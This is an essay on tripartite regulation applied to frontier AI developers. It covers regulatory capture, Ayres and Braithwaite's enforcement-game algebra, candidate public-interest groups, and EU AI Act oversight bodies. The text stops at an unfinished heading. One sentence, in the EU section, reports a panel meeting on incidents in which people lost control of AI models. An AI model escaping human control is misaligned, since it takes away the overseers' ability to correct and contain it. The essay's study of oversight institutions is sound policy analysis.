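# Choosing the public-interest group in tripartite regulation of frontier AI developers, and keeping it from capture

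## What tripartite regulation is and why the third seat matters

In tripartite regulation, or tripartism, a public-interest group takes part in enforcing the law as a full third player beside the regulator and the firm. The group might be a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental organisation in pollution control. It has access to the same information as the regulator, sits in on the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and can go to court itself if it thinks the regulator has let the firm off. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed the theory in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wrote about business regulation in general and drew their examples from factories, building sites and nursing homes. Applied to the companies that build the most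 capable AI systems, tripartism would bring an outside organisation into the negotiations where officials and developers settle what counts as safe enough.

### Why cooperation and capture grow together

Ayres and Braithwaite begin with a regulator and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly. Each time, either side can cooperate or defect. The firm defects by evading the law, and the regulator defects by punishing strictly by the letter of the law. If they met only once, each would do better by defecting whatever the other did, but both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated (game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma). When they meet repeatedly, a firm that cheats can expect a harsher inspector next time, and an inspector who punishes a firm acting in good faith can expect obstruction. This gives cooperation a chance to develop. When both sides cooperate, the inspector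 overlooks technical breaches, and the firm spends its money on reducing harm in ways that no rule requires.

But the same familiarity breeds capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firm it should watch. It also makes corruption easier. A bribe is worth more to a firm when the same official will be back next year, and two people who meet often can sound each other out slowly and at little risk. Ayres and Braithwaite point to police forces, where corruption is concentrated in the squads that deal with the same gamblers and drug traffickers year after year, and is much less common among officers who pursue burglars.

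Governments' standard remedies for capture are to rotate inspectors, narrow their discretion, or give one agency many industries to cover. All of these weaken the relationship between regulator and firm that makes cooperation possible. Tripartism is supposed to solve this dilemma. When Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986), in *Of Manners Gentle*, asked Australian agencies what they did to prevent corruption, some named staff rotation, while others flatly rejected it because they thought long acquaintance with business made regulation work.

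That study is also the main evidence Ayres and Braithwaite offer for the dilemma. Grabosky and Braithwaite approached 101 Australian agencies and interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, in fields from banking and food standards to mine safety. They counted the convictions each agency had won over roughly three years to July 1984. Many had won few or none, and a third had not used their power to prosecute in the three years before the interview. Four features of an agency were associated with fewer convictions, though not all four associations held when the researchers controlled for other differences between agencies.

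| Feature of the agency | Median convictions, 1981–84 | What happened under controls |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms to regulate | 0 with fifty firms or fewer; 30.5 with more than 1,000 | The link held, and grew stronger after allowing for the agency's size |
| A single industry | 2.5 with one industry; 10.5 with several | The link weakened considerably after allowing for the size of the firms |
| The same inspectors regularly meet the same firms | 0.5 with regular contact; 15 without | The link disappeared after allowing for the size of the firms |
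| Inspectors who come from the industry | 1.5 where more than half did; 10 where fewer than a quarter did | The link disappeared after allowing for the agency's size |

In 1992 Ayres and Braithwaite listed all four links but left out the controls, which are important. Sixteen of the agencies dealt mostly with very large companies. Those agencies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 33 at the rest, and all sixteen also had regular contact with the same firms. So the data cannot separate the effect of inspectors' familiarity with a firm from the effect of an agency's wariness of a powerful opponent, as Grabosky and Braithwaite concede. Among agencies whose firms were small or of mixed size, regular contact made almost no difference, with 35.5 convictions per 100 staff where there was regular contact and 37 where there wasn't.

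A further difficulty is that a conviction count measures punishment. A low count could mean that persuasion was working, that the firms had captured the agency, or that officials were afraid of a costly fight. Ayres and Braithwaite accept the first two readings and base their argument on the fact that the figures do not distinguish between them. That seems a fair way to pose the problem, but it is weak proof that close contact causes capture, and Grabosky and Braithwaite regarded the vanished link with industry recruitment as something of a blow to capture theory. For corruption, Ayres and Braithwaite cite a companion analysis of the same agencies, in which allegations were more common where an agency was close to its industry and also punished it regularly. They call its data "highly speculative".

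### The three rights

Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the close relationship in place and add a watcher with powers of its own. They define tripartism by three rights:

1. The group and all its members get access to all the information that the regulator has.
2. The group has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate a deal.
3. The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. (Standing is the legal right to bring an enforcement case.)

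The rights depend on one another. A group that cannot see the evidence cannot tell a firm that complies from one that cheats, and will sometimes attack the wrong one. A group that has the evidence but no seat in the negotiation learns of a deal too late. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a firm that agrees on a pollution plan with the regulator and buys the equipment. An environmental group then hears of the plan, protests publicly and forces the firm to pay for a second solution. Standing to sue gives the firm and the regulator a reason to listen to the group. It also puts pressure on the regulator, because the group can go to court if an official overlooks a serious breach. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to sue rarely, because litigation is expensive and a seat in the negotiation gives them more influence over the result.

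Much of what governments call public participation falls short of this definition. Ayres and Braithwaite say that a bare right to file complaints comes close to exclusion. The third right is the most radical, but English law in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries relied heavily on private citizens to prosecute on the state's behalf, and the United States Congress revived the practice for fraud against the government. The book abbreviates "public interest group" to "PIG", and the notes to the 1991 article use "NGO", but the full term is less distracting.

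Ayres and Braithwaite's clearest illustration is the elected workplace safety representative. In a unionised factory, the workers elect a colleague to deal with safety. When a government inspector visits, the representative may walk round with the inspector, just as the company's safety officer does, and may ask questions at the meeting that closes the inspection. The representative also receives the inspection report and any later letters between the parties. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can pursue the enforcement action that the inspector declined to take. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote in 1992 that recent reforms in most Australian states had followed this model, with minor variations. Victoria then had 14,000 such representatives and 200 government inspectors.

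Tripartite regulation grew out of older practice. Grabosky and Braithwaite had found Australian mines where the state paid some or all of the wages of full-time union inspectors. At some mines, government and union inspectors wrote their findings in the same record book, management added what it had done in response, and anyone who worked there could read it. Outside workplace safety they found very little of the kind, and their other examples of public involvement were volunteers who looked for hazardous products, monitored beaches and guarded historic shipwrecks.

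For evidence on how well such representatives do, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on a 1988 study by Rees of an American programme in which joint committees of workers and managers took over much of the routine safety inspection at their own sites. The committees settled most problems quickly, often without asking whether any regulation covered them. This was a gain because the programme's designers estimated that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that caused lost working time. In serious disagreements, however, managers refused any change unless the workers could show that the rules required it. Some managers announced what the rules meant without giving reasons, and the workers deferred, so formal rights had not made the two sides equal. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a third party with no power base and no source of expertise will fail, and that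 the state may have to pay for its lawyers and technical advisers.

### The limits Ayres and Braithwaite set

The simple model, with one group in the third seat, is for applying existing rules. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that extending tripartism to writing rules might have merit, but that a single group would then be too narrow a basis for public participation. They describe their case as purely theoretical. They write that tripartism is "not a practical proposal ready for implementation", and that anyone who wants to use it has to study the particular field first. They don't discuss what it costs compared with ordinary regulation. They planned to try it where it looked least likely to succeed, among nursing home residents, who are often too frail or frightened to complain. Even if it worked, they hoped for credible watchdogs more than for equal partners.

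Scott observes in *The Regulatory State and Beyond* that *Responsive Regulation* has been influential mostly for what it says about the state, above all its advice that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to harsher sanctions when persuasion fails. Scholars and officials were slower to take up the part about community groups, and Scott counts himself among those who had misread it. The book's fame is therefore a poor guide to how much the third seat has been tested.

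### From factories to frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, analyse data and carry out long tasks for users. The same abilities can make them dangerous, for instance if a model can help someone create a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger, such as guarding the model more closely or holding back its release.

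A regulator checking adherence has to find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, interpreted the results honestly and took the steps it committed to. Most of the evidence is inside the company.

A frontier AI regulator would work in much the same conditions that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. It would oversee only a handful of developers, all in one industry. The same officials would deal with the same companies model after model, and many of the people who understand the technology well enough to inspect it have worked for one of those companies. Of the features examined in the Australian study, a small number of firms had the link with few convictions that held up best after controls, and the nine agencies with fifty firms or fewer won no convictions at all. Figures on Australian agencies from the 1980s are not a forecast for AI, but they suggest that a regulator with so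 few firms to watch will be slow to punish them, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the reason is good cooperation or capture.

Safety frameworks also fit the theory a little awkwardly, because the developer writes them. The closest match in *Responsive Regulation* is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm drafts its own rules, the government ratifies them, and the government can enforce them if the firm's own enforcement fails. A group in the third seat could reasonably ask whether a developer had kept to its framework. Whether the framework demands enough is a question about writing rules, which the simple model was never meant to address. The right to sue is only as useful as the legal duties that current AI laws attach to these documents.

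### Who gets the seat, and who guards the group

Anyone who wants to set up a third seat has to decide which group should hold it and who will watch that group. Firms can win over the group just as they can win over regulators, and any watcher added above it could be won over too. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this problem, writing of groups "caught with their snouts in the trough". Their answer is contestability, which means that another group, or new leaders within the same group, could always take over the seat.

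On the first question they offer several criteria of their own. The state, or a peak council (a federation of public-interest groups), should pick the group best able to contest the public interest that the particular statute protects. They deliberately chose "contest" over "represent". They also did not require pure motives, since a union defends its own members and the association of flour millers might be the best-informed critic of a deal that keeps wheat prices high. The state should refuse the seat to any group without a democratic constitution. Popular support also counts, so a group with a shrinking following can lose its place to one that is growing. Finally, groups should compete for the seat, and people within the group should compete for the job of negotiator.

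Their criteria do not include rotating the seat among groups. When they discuss rotation, they mean moving officials around, and they credit tripartism with tackling capture "by means other than rotation of personnel". They wanted the three parties to keep dealing with one another until capture or corruption became a problem. Passing the seat from group to group on a timetable would therefore add to their theory. It also conflicts with the argument they started from, because a group that knows it will soon be gone has less reason to build a working relationship with anyone.

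## What a third party adds to the cost of capture

When a public-interest group is added as a third party, a firm that wants to capture the regulator has to win over the group as well, because the group can go to court over anything the regulator lets pass. Ayres and Braithwaite formalize this in a small game-theoretic model. They also use it to distinguish harmful capture from a kind they welcome, and to show what must be true of a group before its presence adds to the firm's cost of capture.

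### The enforcement game

The game comes from John Scholz, who used it to model pollution control. In his example, a firm emits sulphur and the law requires a scrubber. If both sides cooperate, the firm spends $2 million on a cleaner production method and removes 100 tons a year. If the firm evades the law while the regulator stays lenient, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the firm adopts the cleaner method in good faith and the regulator then insists on the scrubber as well, the firm spends $4 million and removes 125 tons. If both defect, the firm spends $3 million on following the letter of the law and removes 75 tons.

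Ayres and Braithwaite convert both players' payoffs into money and make them symmetric. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment payoff, P. The order is T > R > P > S, and 2R is greater than T + S, so mutual cooperation yields the highest total.

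Some invented numbers make the rest easier to follow. Let T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0.

| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator punishes strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 8, regulator 8 | Firm 0, regulator 10 |
| Firm cheats | Firm 10, regulator 0 | Firm 6, regulator 6 |

The regulator's payoff stands for whatever the law protects, such as clean air. It leaves out the firm's profits.

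### Two thresholds and three kinds of capture

In this model, a guardian is captured to the extent that it cares about the firm's payoff. The guardian values any outcome at α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times the guardian's own, where α, the degree of capture, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the firm is cheating. If the guardian tolerates the cheating, the firm gets T and the guardian gets S, so the guardian values tolerating it at αT + (1 − α)S. If the guardian punishes the firm, both get P, so it values punishing at P for any α. The guardian will tolerate the cheating once α reaches (P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 in the example.

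If the firm is complying, a guardian that punishes it anyway values the result at αS + (1 − α)T, and one that leaves it alone gets R. The guardian stops punishing the compliant firm once α reaches (T − R)/(T − S), or 0.2.

The effect of capture on welfare depends on whether the firm and the guardian were cooperating or fighting beforehand. Ayres and Braithwaite call it *inefficient capture* when the two were cooperating and the guardian lets the firm start cheating. In the example, the total payoff falls from 16 to 10. In *zero-sum capture*, the two were fighting, and the guardian gives up while the firm goes on cheating. Despite the name, the total can rise or fall. Ayres and Braithwaite expect it usually to fall, as it does here from 12 to 10, and add that this kind of capture rewards cheats over firms that obey the law. *Efficient capture* also starts from a fight, but the guardian stops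 punishing good-faith compliance and the firm responds by complying. The total rises from 12 to 16, and both sides gain.

Guardians who give the firm's interests enough weight welcome efficient capture because an uncaptured regulator ignores the harm it does to the firm, which is also part of society. A guardian with α = 0.5 weighs both sides equally. The threshold for welcoming efficient capture is always below 0.5, because 2R > T + S. By the same algebra, the threshold for tolerating a cheat is above 0.5 whenever tolerance leaves a smaller total payoff than punishment would. A guardian who weighs the two sides equally will therefore leave honest firms alone and still punish cheats whose gains are smaller than the harm they do.

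Ayres and Braithwaite even recommend that each player give the other's welfare a weight of 0.5. They see a legal version of the same idea in statutes that require compliance only as far as is "reasonably practicable", and they would have courts strike down a group's enforcement action when it frustrates efficient capture. They reject bribery as an unacceptable way for an official to reach a decision, even though the algebra alone would justify a bribe that moved a regulator to α = 0.2.

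### Why the least captured guardian sets the price

The group can enforce the law on its own. If the regulator overlooks a breach and the group prosecutes, the firm ends up with P, as it would if the regulator had acted, and its spending on the regulator is wasted. The effective degree of capture is therefore the α of the least captured guardian. A rational firm won't pay to capture one guardian more than the rest, so it will bring each to the same level. If every guardian costs the same to capture, N groups multiply the firm's bill by N + 1.

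Suppose α = L/3, where L is the sum the firm spends on each guardian. Tolerance of cheating then costs 1.8 per guardian, and efficient capture costs 0.6. The firm's payoff is 6 under mutual defection, 10 with tolerance and 8 with efficient capture.

| Groups beside the regulator | Firm's net gain from tolerance of cheating | Firm's net gain from efficient capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 |
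| 1 | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 − 7.2 = −3.2 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 |

When the firm faces only the regulator, it does best by buying tolerance and cheating. With one public-interest group involved, it does better to buy only efficient capture and comply. With two groups, buying tolerance costs the firm more than it gains.

If the two sides were already cooperating, the firm has less to gain from cheating, because its payoff rises only from 8 to 10. The firm then gains 0.2 from buying tolerance when there is only a regulator, but loses 1.6 when there is also one group. In this example, at least, it is easier for a single group to preserve cooperation than to restore it.

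The last row of the table shows the risk of simply adding groups. With three of them, even efficient capture loses money, so the firm and its guardians stay in mutual defection. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that tripartism could raise the price of the capture they want to keep. Their remedy is a regulatory culture in which colleagues disapprove equally of anyone who punishes an honest firm and anyone who sells out to a cheating one. Suppose such disapproval lowers a guardian's payoff by 1 in either case. The thresholds move apart, to 0.1 for efficient capture and 0.7 for tolerance. Efficient capture is then still worth buying with three groups (it nets 0.8), while tolerance loses money with only one. The remedy works in this example, but Ayres and Braithwaite concede that there is evidence of mildness among regulators and none among groups, and a zealous group would seek punishment even when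 the firm was complying.

They also think that N + 1 understates the deterrent. They argue that some activists would refuse any offer, and that a company would be foolish to try to bribe someone like Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them can't be bribed, in which case the firm has wasted what it spent on the others. Under perfect contestability, they write, the number of bribes is infinite, because someone is always ready to replace a leader or group that sells out. No real field comes close to that, and they admit that economic markets rarely fit the theory they borrowed the idea from.

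### Where the multiplication breaks down

The N + 1 result holds only if the group costs about as much to capture as the regulator, and a small charity may cost far less. If the group in the example costs a third as much, the firm nets 1.6 from buying tolerance from both guardians and 1.2 from efficient capture, so it goes back to cheating. Starting from mutual defection, adding the group stops the firm from cheating only if the group costs more than two-thirds as much as the regulator. Where cooperation is already in place, cheating becomes a loss once the group costs just over a ninth as much.

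The size of the stakes matters even more. If every payoff in the game is multiplied by ten and the price of capture stays the same, the thresholds don't move, but tolerance is worth 40 to a firm that starts from mutual defection, and it would take 22 groups to make tolerance cost more than it yields. The price of capture might well rise with the stakes, since people who know what their silence is worth can ask for more. Still, releasing a frontier model on schedule may be worth far more to its developer than the whole budget of any group likely to hold the seat, so even a doubled price could be small compared with the developer's gain.

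Each group must also be able to act alone. If a prosecution needs the regulator's consent, the firm has to capture only the regulator, and the group adds nothing to the cost. If a regulator and two groups decide by majority, the firm has to capture only two of the three, so the second group adds nothing. Besides the legal right to act, a group needs the means and the courage to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that most elected safety representatives will not start enforcement action against their own employer. In the algebra, a group that never sues is the same as one the firm has captured without spending anything.

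Finally, the formula adds up the cost of capturing each group, which assumes that the firm must capture each one separately and that money spent on one has no effect on the others. Two groups that depend on the same donor should count as one, because whoever influences the donor influences both. The same is true of two groups whose leaders expect their next job from the same developer. The formula should use the number of independent sources of resistance, which may be well below the number of organisations with a seat.

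### Capture that nobody pays for

So far, capture has been something that has to be paid for. Ayres and Braithwaite list the omission of unpaid capture as a limit of their model. People in a capitalist economy may come to identify the interests of business with their own. Officials may also want a quiet working life. Fighting is unpleasant, especially in court, and people often give way when they would do better to fight. John Braithwaite's interviews in nursing home regulation suggested that some inspectors had left the industry for government because they wanted a job with fewer worries.

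They reply to the second problem that when a public-interest group is watching, a regulator who gives in to the firm gets a conflict with the group instead, so the motive of avoiding conflict "evaporates". This is convincing for the regulator, who no longer has a peaceful option, but it doesn't cover the group. A group whose negotiators dislike confrontation could give in to the firm for the same reason, and only their own members or a rival group would challenge them.

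Taking part in negotiations may even encourage this. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study by Kagan of the agency that ran the United States wage and price freeze of 1971. Applicants were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer when they made their case in person as when they wrote, and this held for small businesses, giant corporations and unions alike. Kagan's explanation was that officials had to attend to the problems of applicants they met. Ayres and Braithwaite count this in favour of face-to-face negotiation, because it leads each side to consider the other's interests. They also note that with only two parties, nothing stops an official from tolerating cheating. A public-interest group that joins as the third party also meets the firm face to face, and its negotiators can develop the same sympathy without the firm spending anything.

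The problem of a shared outlook is harder to answer. In an interview with ProMarket, an economics publication, the law professor James Kwak discusses *cultural capture*, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook. The traditional theory of capture instead focuses on bribes, revolving doors and political donations. Kwak thought cultural capture had become less common by the time of the interview. But where it does occur, the same conferences, professional friendships and received ideas can shape the regulator and every group at once, so adding guardians doesn't raise the firm's costs.

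*A Theory of Soft Capture* describes another route to capture, through information. In its model, a government asks a regulator to report what kind of firm it is dealing with. Finding out accurately is expensive for the regulator, and the firm offers a less accurate account for free. The regulator passes on that account to save the cost of its own inquiry, and the firm profits from the government's ignorance. The regulator's and the firm's interests coincide without any exchange of favours. Tripartism entitles a public-interest group to all the information the regulator has, but if all of it came from the firm, the group will reach the same mistaken conclusion. A group makes this form of capture harder only if it can gather or test evidence for itself. That is difficult in frontier AI, where most of the evidence about a model's safety is held inside the company.

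These routes support an objection raised the year after the book appeared. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* (*Critical Review*, 1993) called the arguments for giving public-interest groups enforcement powers suggestive, but said Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough how subtle and varied interest groups' influence can be. It concluded that their proposals were unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

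The best answer comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's own book and does not depend on lobbying budgets. They argue that firms usually win because the costs of regulation fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread over a public too scattered to organise. Giving that public an organisation with real power addresses this cause directly, however firms exert their influence. It doesn't require mass participation. In the consumer federation Braithwaite once headed, few members read the reports their representatives brought back from government committees, but enough did to oust a representative occasionally.

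They add an argument from bargaining. An honest regulator asks for what the law requires and the firm asks for less, so the result falls short of the law. A group that asks for more than the law requires pulls the result back towards it. By their reckoning the group makes things worse only if it matches the firm in power and its demand lies more than twice as far above the legal standard as the firm's lies below. (If the outcome is a plain average of the three positions, the figure is two and a half times.)

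This is a good answer to the claim that a third party makes no difference, but a weaker one to the objection as a whole, because it assumes the group will keep wanting more than the firm does, and subtle influence can change what the group wants. Ayres and Braithwaite regard N + 1 as a low estimate of what a third seat adds to the cost of capture. But that estimate is too high where influence reaches the regulator and the group through the same channels, and the true multiple may then be close to one.

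### What a friendly guardian learns

Later writers have extended the case for efficient capture to its effect on the information a regulator receives, which Ayres and Braithwaite touched on only lightly. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that industry knows things nobody else knows and has more reason to tell a friendly regulator than a hostile one. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States. Since 1975 the FAA has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of sanctions, and between 1990 and 2009 it signed agreements for such programmes with 73 carriers. In 2001 it guaranteed by regulation that it would not punish anyone on the basis of a voluntary report or release the reports to third parties under freedom of information law. Use of the programmes grew, and one estimate puts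 the number of reports at about 900,000. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, though Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the decline.

Reiss also describes a failure at the same agency. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes violated a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the problem as early as 2003, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers and nothing happened. FAA staff even warned the airline of coming inspections. Reiss concludes that only empirical research can show when closeness helps and when it harms, and that calling a relationship "capture" in advance makes it harder to find out.

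One of the two FAA cases supports adding a third party, and the other counts against it. A group that had seen the inspector's warning in 2003, and had the right to sue, could have forced action four years earlier. But airlines agreed to report freely partly because of a promise to keep third parties out, and tripartism would give a third party access to everything. If developers respond by telling the regulator less, adding the group raises the cost of capture but leaves both the group and the regulator with worse information. The payoff game omits this loss because it assumes that the players can already tell a compliant firm from a cheat.

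Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, formalizes the argument. As in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, capture changes what the official wants. But in Tai's model, the industry can either spend on influence that only captures the official, or produce information that captures the official and also reduces uncertainty about the right policy. The industry has less reason to produce this information if nothing can sway the official. The best appointee is therefore someone who starts out more opposed to the industry than the appointing government is, but whom the industry can win over by actions that improve the policy. Tai illustrates this with two sets of rules made by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

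Tai was writing about public officials. If the result also applies to public-interest groups, it counts against choosing the immovable activist whom Ayres and Braithwaite admired, because a developer gains little by producing better evidence for someone it can never persuade. A better choice would be a group that starts further from the developer's position than the public does and moves closer only when the developer shows it something new about the risk.

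## Defining the seat before filling it

Whether a persuadable group is better than one that won't change its position depends on what the group is there to do. Before comparing candidates, whoever creates the seat should decide which public interest the statute protects, which decisions the group will take part in, and what powers it will have.

### The interest, the decisions and the powers

Ayres and Braithwaite briefly imagine a committee that would set the conditions for brothel licences, and suggest the women's movement, the church or a prostitutes' union for the third seat. The committee would try to slow the spread of AIDS, protect the neighbourhood, prevent assaults on prostitutes, and keep teenage girls from being ensnared. A union would probably fight hardest to prevent assaults, and a church to protect the neighbourhood or the girls. Choosing the best group therefore requires first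 deciding which aim matters most.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Both use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is roughly the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Many of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer, so the public-interest group has to be willing to fight for strangers. A privacy law would call for a different group, and safety and privacy can conflict. For example, a developer that scans its users' conversations for signs of weapon-making lowers the catastrophic risk but intrudes on the users' privacy.

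*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), draws a useful distinction for choosing which decisions the group should join. *Compliance assurance* checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and *adequacy assurance* checks whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let private examiners help with compliance but leave adequacy to the government alone, because judgements about adequacy shape future rules. Ayres and Braithwaite made much the same distinction when they confined a single group to applying existing rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency had tried three-sided negotiation over the standards themselves. Most people thought it better than making rules through litigation, but critics complained of a "closed shop".

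A seat limited to compliance would cover decisions such as whether to investigate, whether the evidence shows a breach, and what the developer must do to put it right. This leaves a gap because, as ARI points out, developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. If a developer is about to miss a commitment and rewrites it first, the group has no breach to contest. The group should therefore at least see proposed revisions in advance. It should also be able to challenge any revision a developer makes while testing a model that the old wording would cover.

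The seat's powers also affect which groups are suitable. A group that cannot see the regulator's files has to produce its own evidence, so it needs researchers. If it can see the files but cannot sue, it needs enough members or press attention to make officials listen. If it has all three rights of tripartism, it needs lawyers, people who can interpret test results, and the restraint to sue rarely.

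### Why a self-interested group can qualify

Ayres and Braithwaite give the seat to the group best able to contest the public interest. This is an easier test than representing the public, which would require a group to show that it knew what the public wanted. To contest the public interest, a group needs only the motive and the means to object when the regulator and the firm settle for less than the legislature intended. Ayres and Braithwaite expect most such groups to have private interests of their own. They also accept Meidinger's argument that no objective standard separates public interests from private ones, because people's concerns about themselves usually lead them to notice public problems.

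For a law on the quality of cars, they suggest the trade association of car-rental firms. These firms buy cars in bulk and lose money when one breaks down, so they know more about defects than a private buyer does and have more reason to complain. Flour millers would be good critics of a deal on wheat prices, because they pay those prices, but they would be no use as guardians of a law on the price of flour, which they sell. A private interest qualifies a group only where it aligns with the purpose of the law.

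The enforcement game suggests a test for choosing the group. A suitable group would object if the firm were cheating and leave it alone if it were complying.

Insurers do fairly well on this test. Ayres and Braithwaite mention cases from American standard-setting in which insurance representatives pushed for tough standards to control losses. A company that insured a frontier developer against claims could lose money if the developer skipped a safety test, and would gain nothing by delaying a safe model. However, an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay. It can protect itself by capping the policy, excluding the worst risks or charging a higher premium, none of which necessarily makes the model safer. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the insurer, a bigger one costs it nothing more. The insurer also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which is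 its customer.

Business customers are the closest match to the car-rental firms, and European Union law already gives them a role. In July 2026 the European Commission published details of its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The channel lets companies that build their own AI systems on another developer's model complain that the developer has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the EU's AI Act. Those duties include supplying technical documentation and, for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. Any person or organisation can use the Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, but not for complaints about those three articles. A safety charity that builds no AI systems therefore cannot use either channel to complain about a developer's risk testing, though a firm that sells a chatbot built on the developer's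 model can complain through the downstream channel.

A business customer may not want to complain, though, because it depends on the developer for its models and usually wants the newest one as soon as possible. If the developer skipped a test for biological misuse, the customer would get its model sooner, and other people would bear most of the risk. Business customers are good candidates for contesting poor documentation or weak security, which hurt them directly, but they are likely to be too lenient for a seat concerned with catastrophes.

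A rival developer in the seat is likely to be too harsh. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that where the government regulates only the dominant firm in an industry, that firm's unregulated competitors would be the best watchdogs against capture. A rival AI company understands the technology and loses business when the regulator lets a competitor cut corners. But it also gains when the regulator delays a competitor that has done nothing wrong, and the seat would let it read that competitor's confidential files. Companies that sell safety testing have a similar problem, since they would profit from pushing for more tests, whether or not the tests were needed.

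Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most laws restraining business will have a suitable group, because such laws rarely pass unless some organisation has pushed for them. SB 53 fits this pattern. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. A law's sponsors are a sensible place to start looking for candidates, but sponsorship alone doesn't qualify them, because checking a developer's test results takes different skills from getting a bill passed.

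### What the EU AI Act offers

The AI Act provides for two bodies of outsiders, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. The Commission announced the appointments to both on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Two months later its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, began enforcing the Act together with national authorities.

Under Article 67 of the AI Act, the Commission chooses the organisations that sit on the forum and has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Two EU agencies and three standards bodies have permanent places. According to its page on the *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission picked the other 174 members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms that it can renew once. The forum meets at least twice a year and gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, another EU body it advises.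 The Commission must also consult the forum when preparing requests for technical standards, as *The Advisory Forum* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains. Article 67 gives the forum no right to see a developer's files or take part in any negotiation.

The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum is the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how the Act is applied, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the forum. ECNL counted 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, or about a fifth. The European Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and in that time it prepared guidelines on prohibited and high-risk AI without the forum. In July 2026 the forum still had no rules of procedure and no co-chairs.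 Many organisations want to take part. The signatories of a *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which Statewatch published, include Amnesty International, the European Consumer Organisation and a federation of public service unions.

The scientific panel has stronger powers, but its members are individuals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. They must be impartial and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Most work in universities, according to the Commission's page on the *AI Scientific Panel*. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

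Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs a majority of the panel (31 of the 60 members). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it may close the alert.

Getting information also takes several steps:

1. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members) to ask for documents from a developer.
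2. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and can refuse, giving reasons.
3. If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the documents. Only the rapporteur and the two members assisting with the task may see them, under confidentiality rules.

Article 92 adds a more direct route by letting the Commission appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can also ask the developer for access to the model, including its source code. Before the Commission asks, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party in this sort of meeting, but the article doesn't provide for one. If the AI Office takes action after an alert, three panel members advise the Commission on what to do. That comes closest to a seat at the table,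 but the members have no independent say in the result.

The Act therefore separates the people who may see confidential evidence from the organisations that might contest it. Consumer and civil-liberties groups can join the forum but have no right to that evidence. Panel members can get some of it, but they must be impartial and have no members or supporters to answer to.

Article 110 comes closest to granting standing, by adding the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. The directive lets approved consumer organisations sue when a business breaks one of those laws in a way that harms, or may harm, consumers as a group. This could give them real power in a case about misleading or defective AI products. It is less certain to work for a skipped test for biological misuse, because the organisation would have to persuade a court that the omission threatened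 consumers' interests. It would also have to build the case without the regulator's files.

### What American laws and proposals offer

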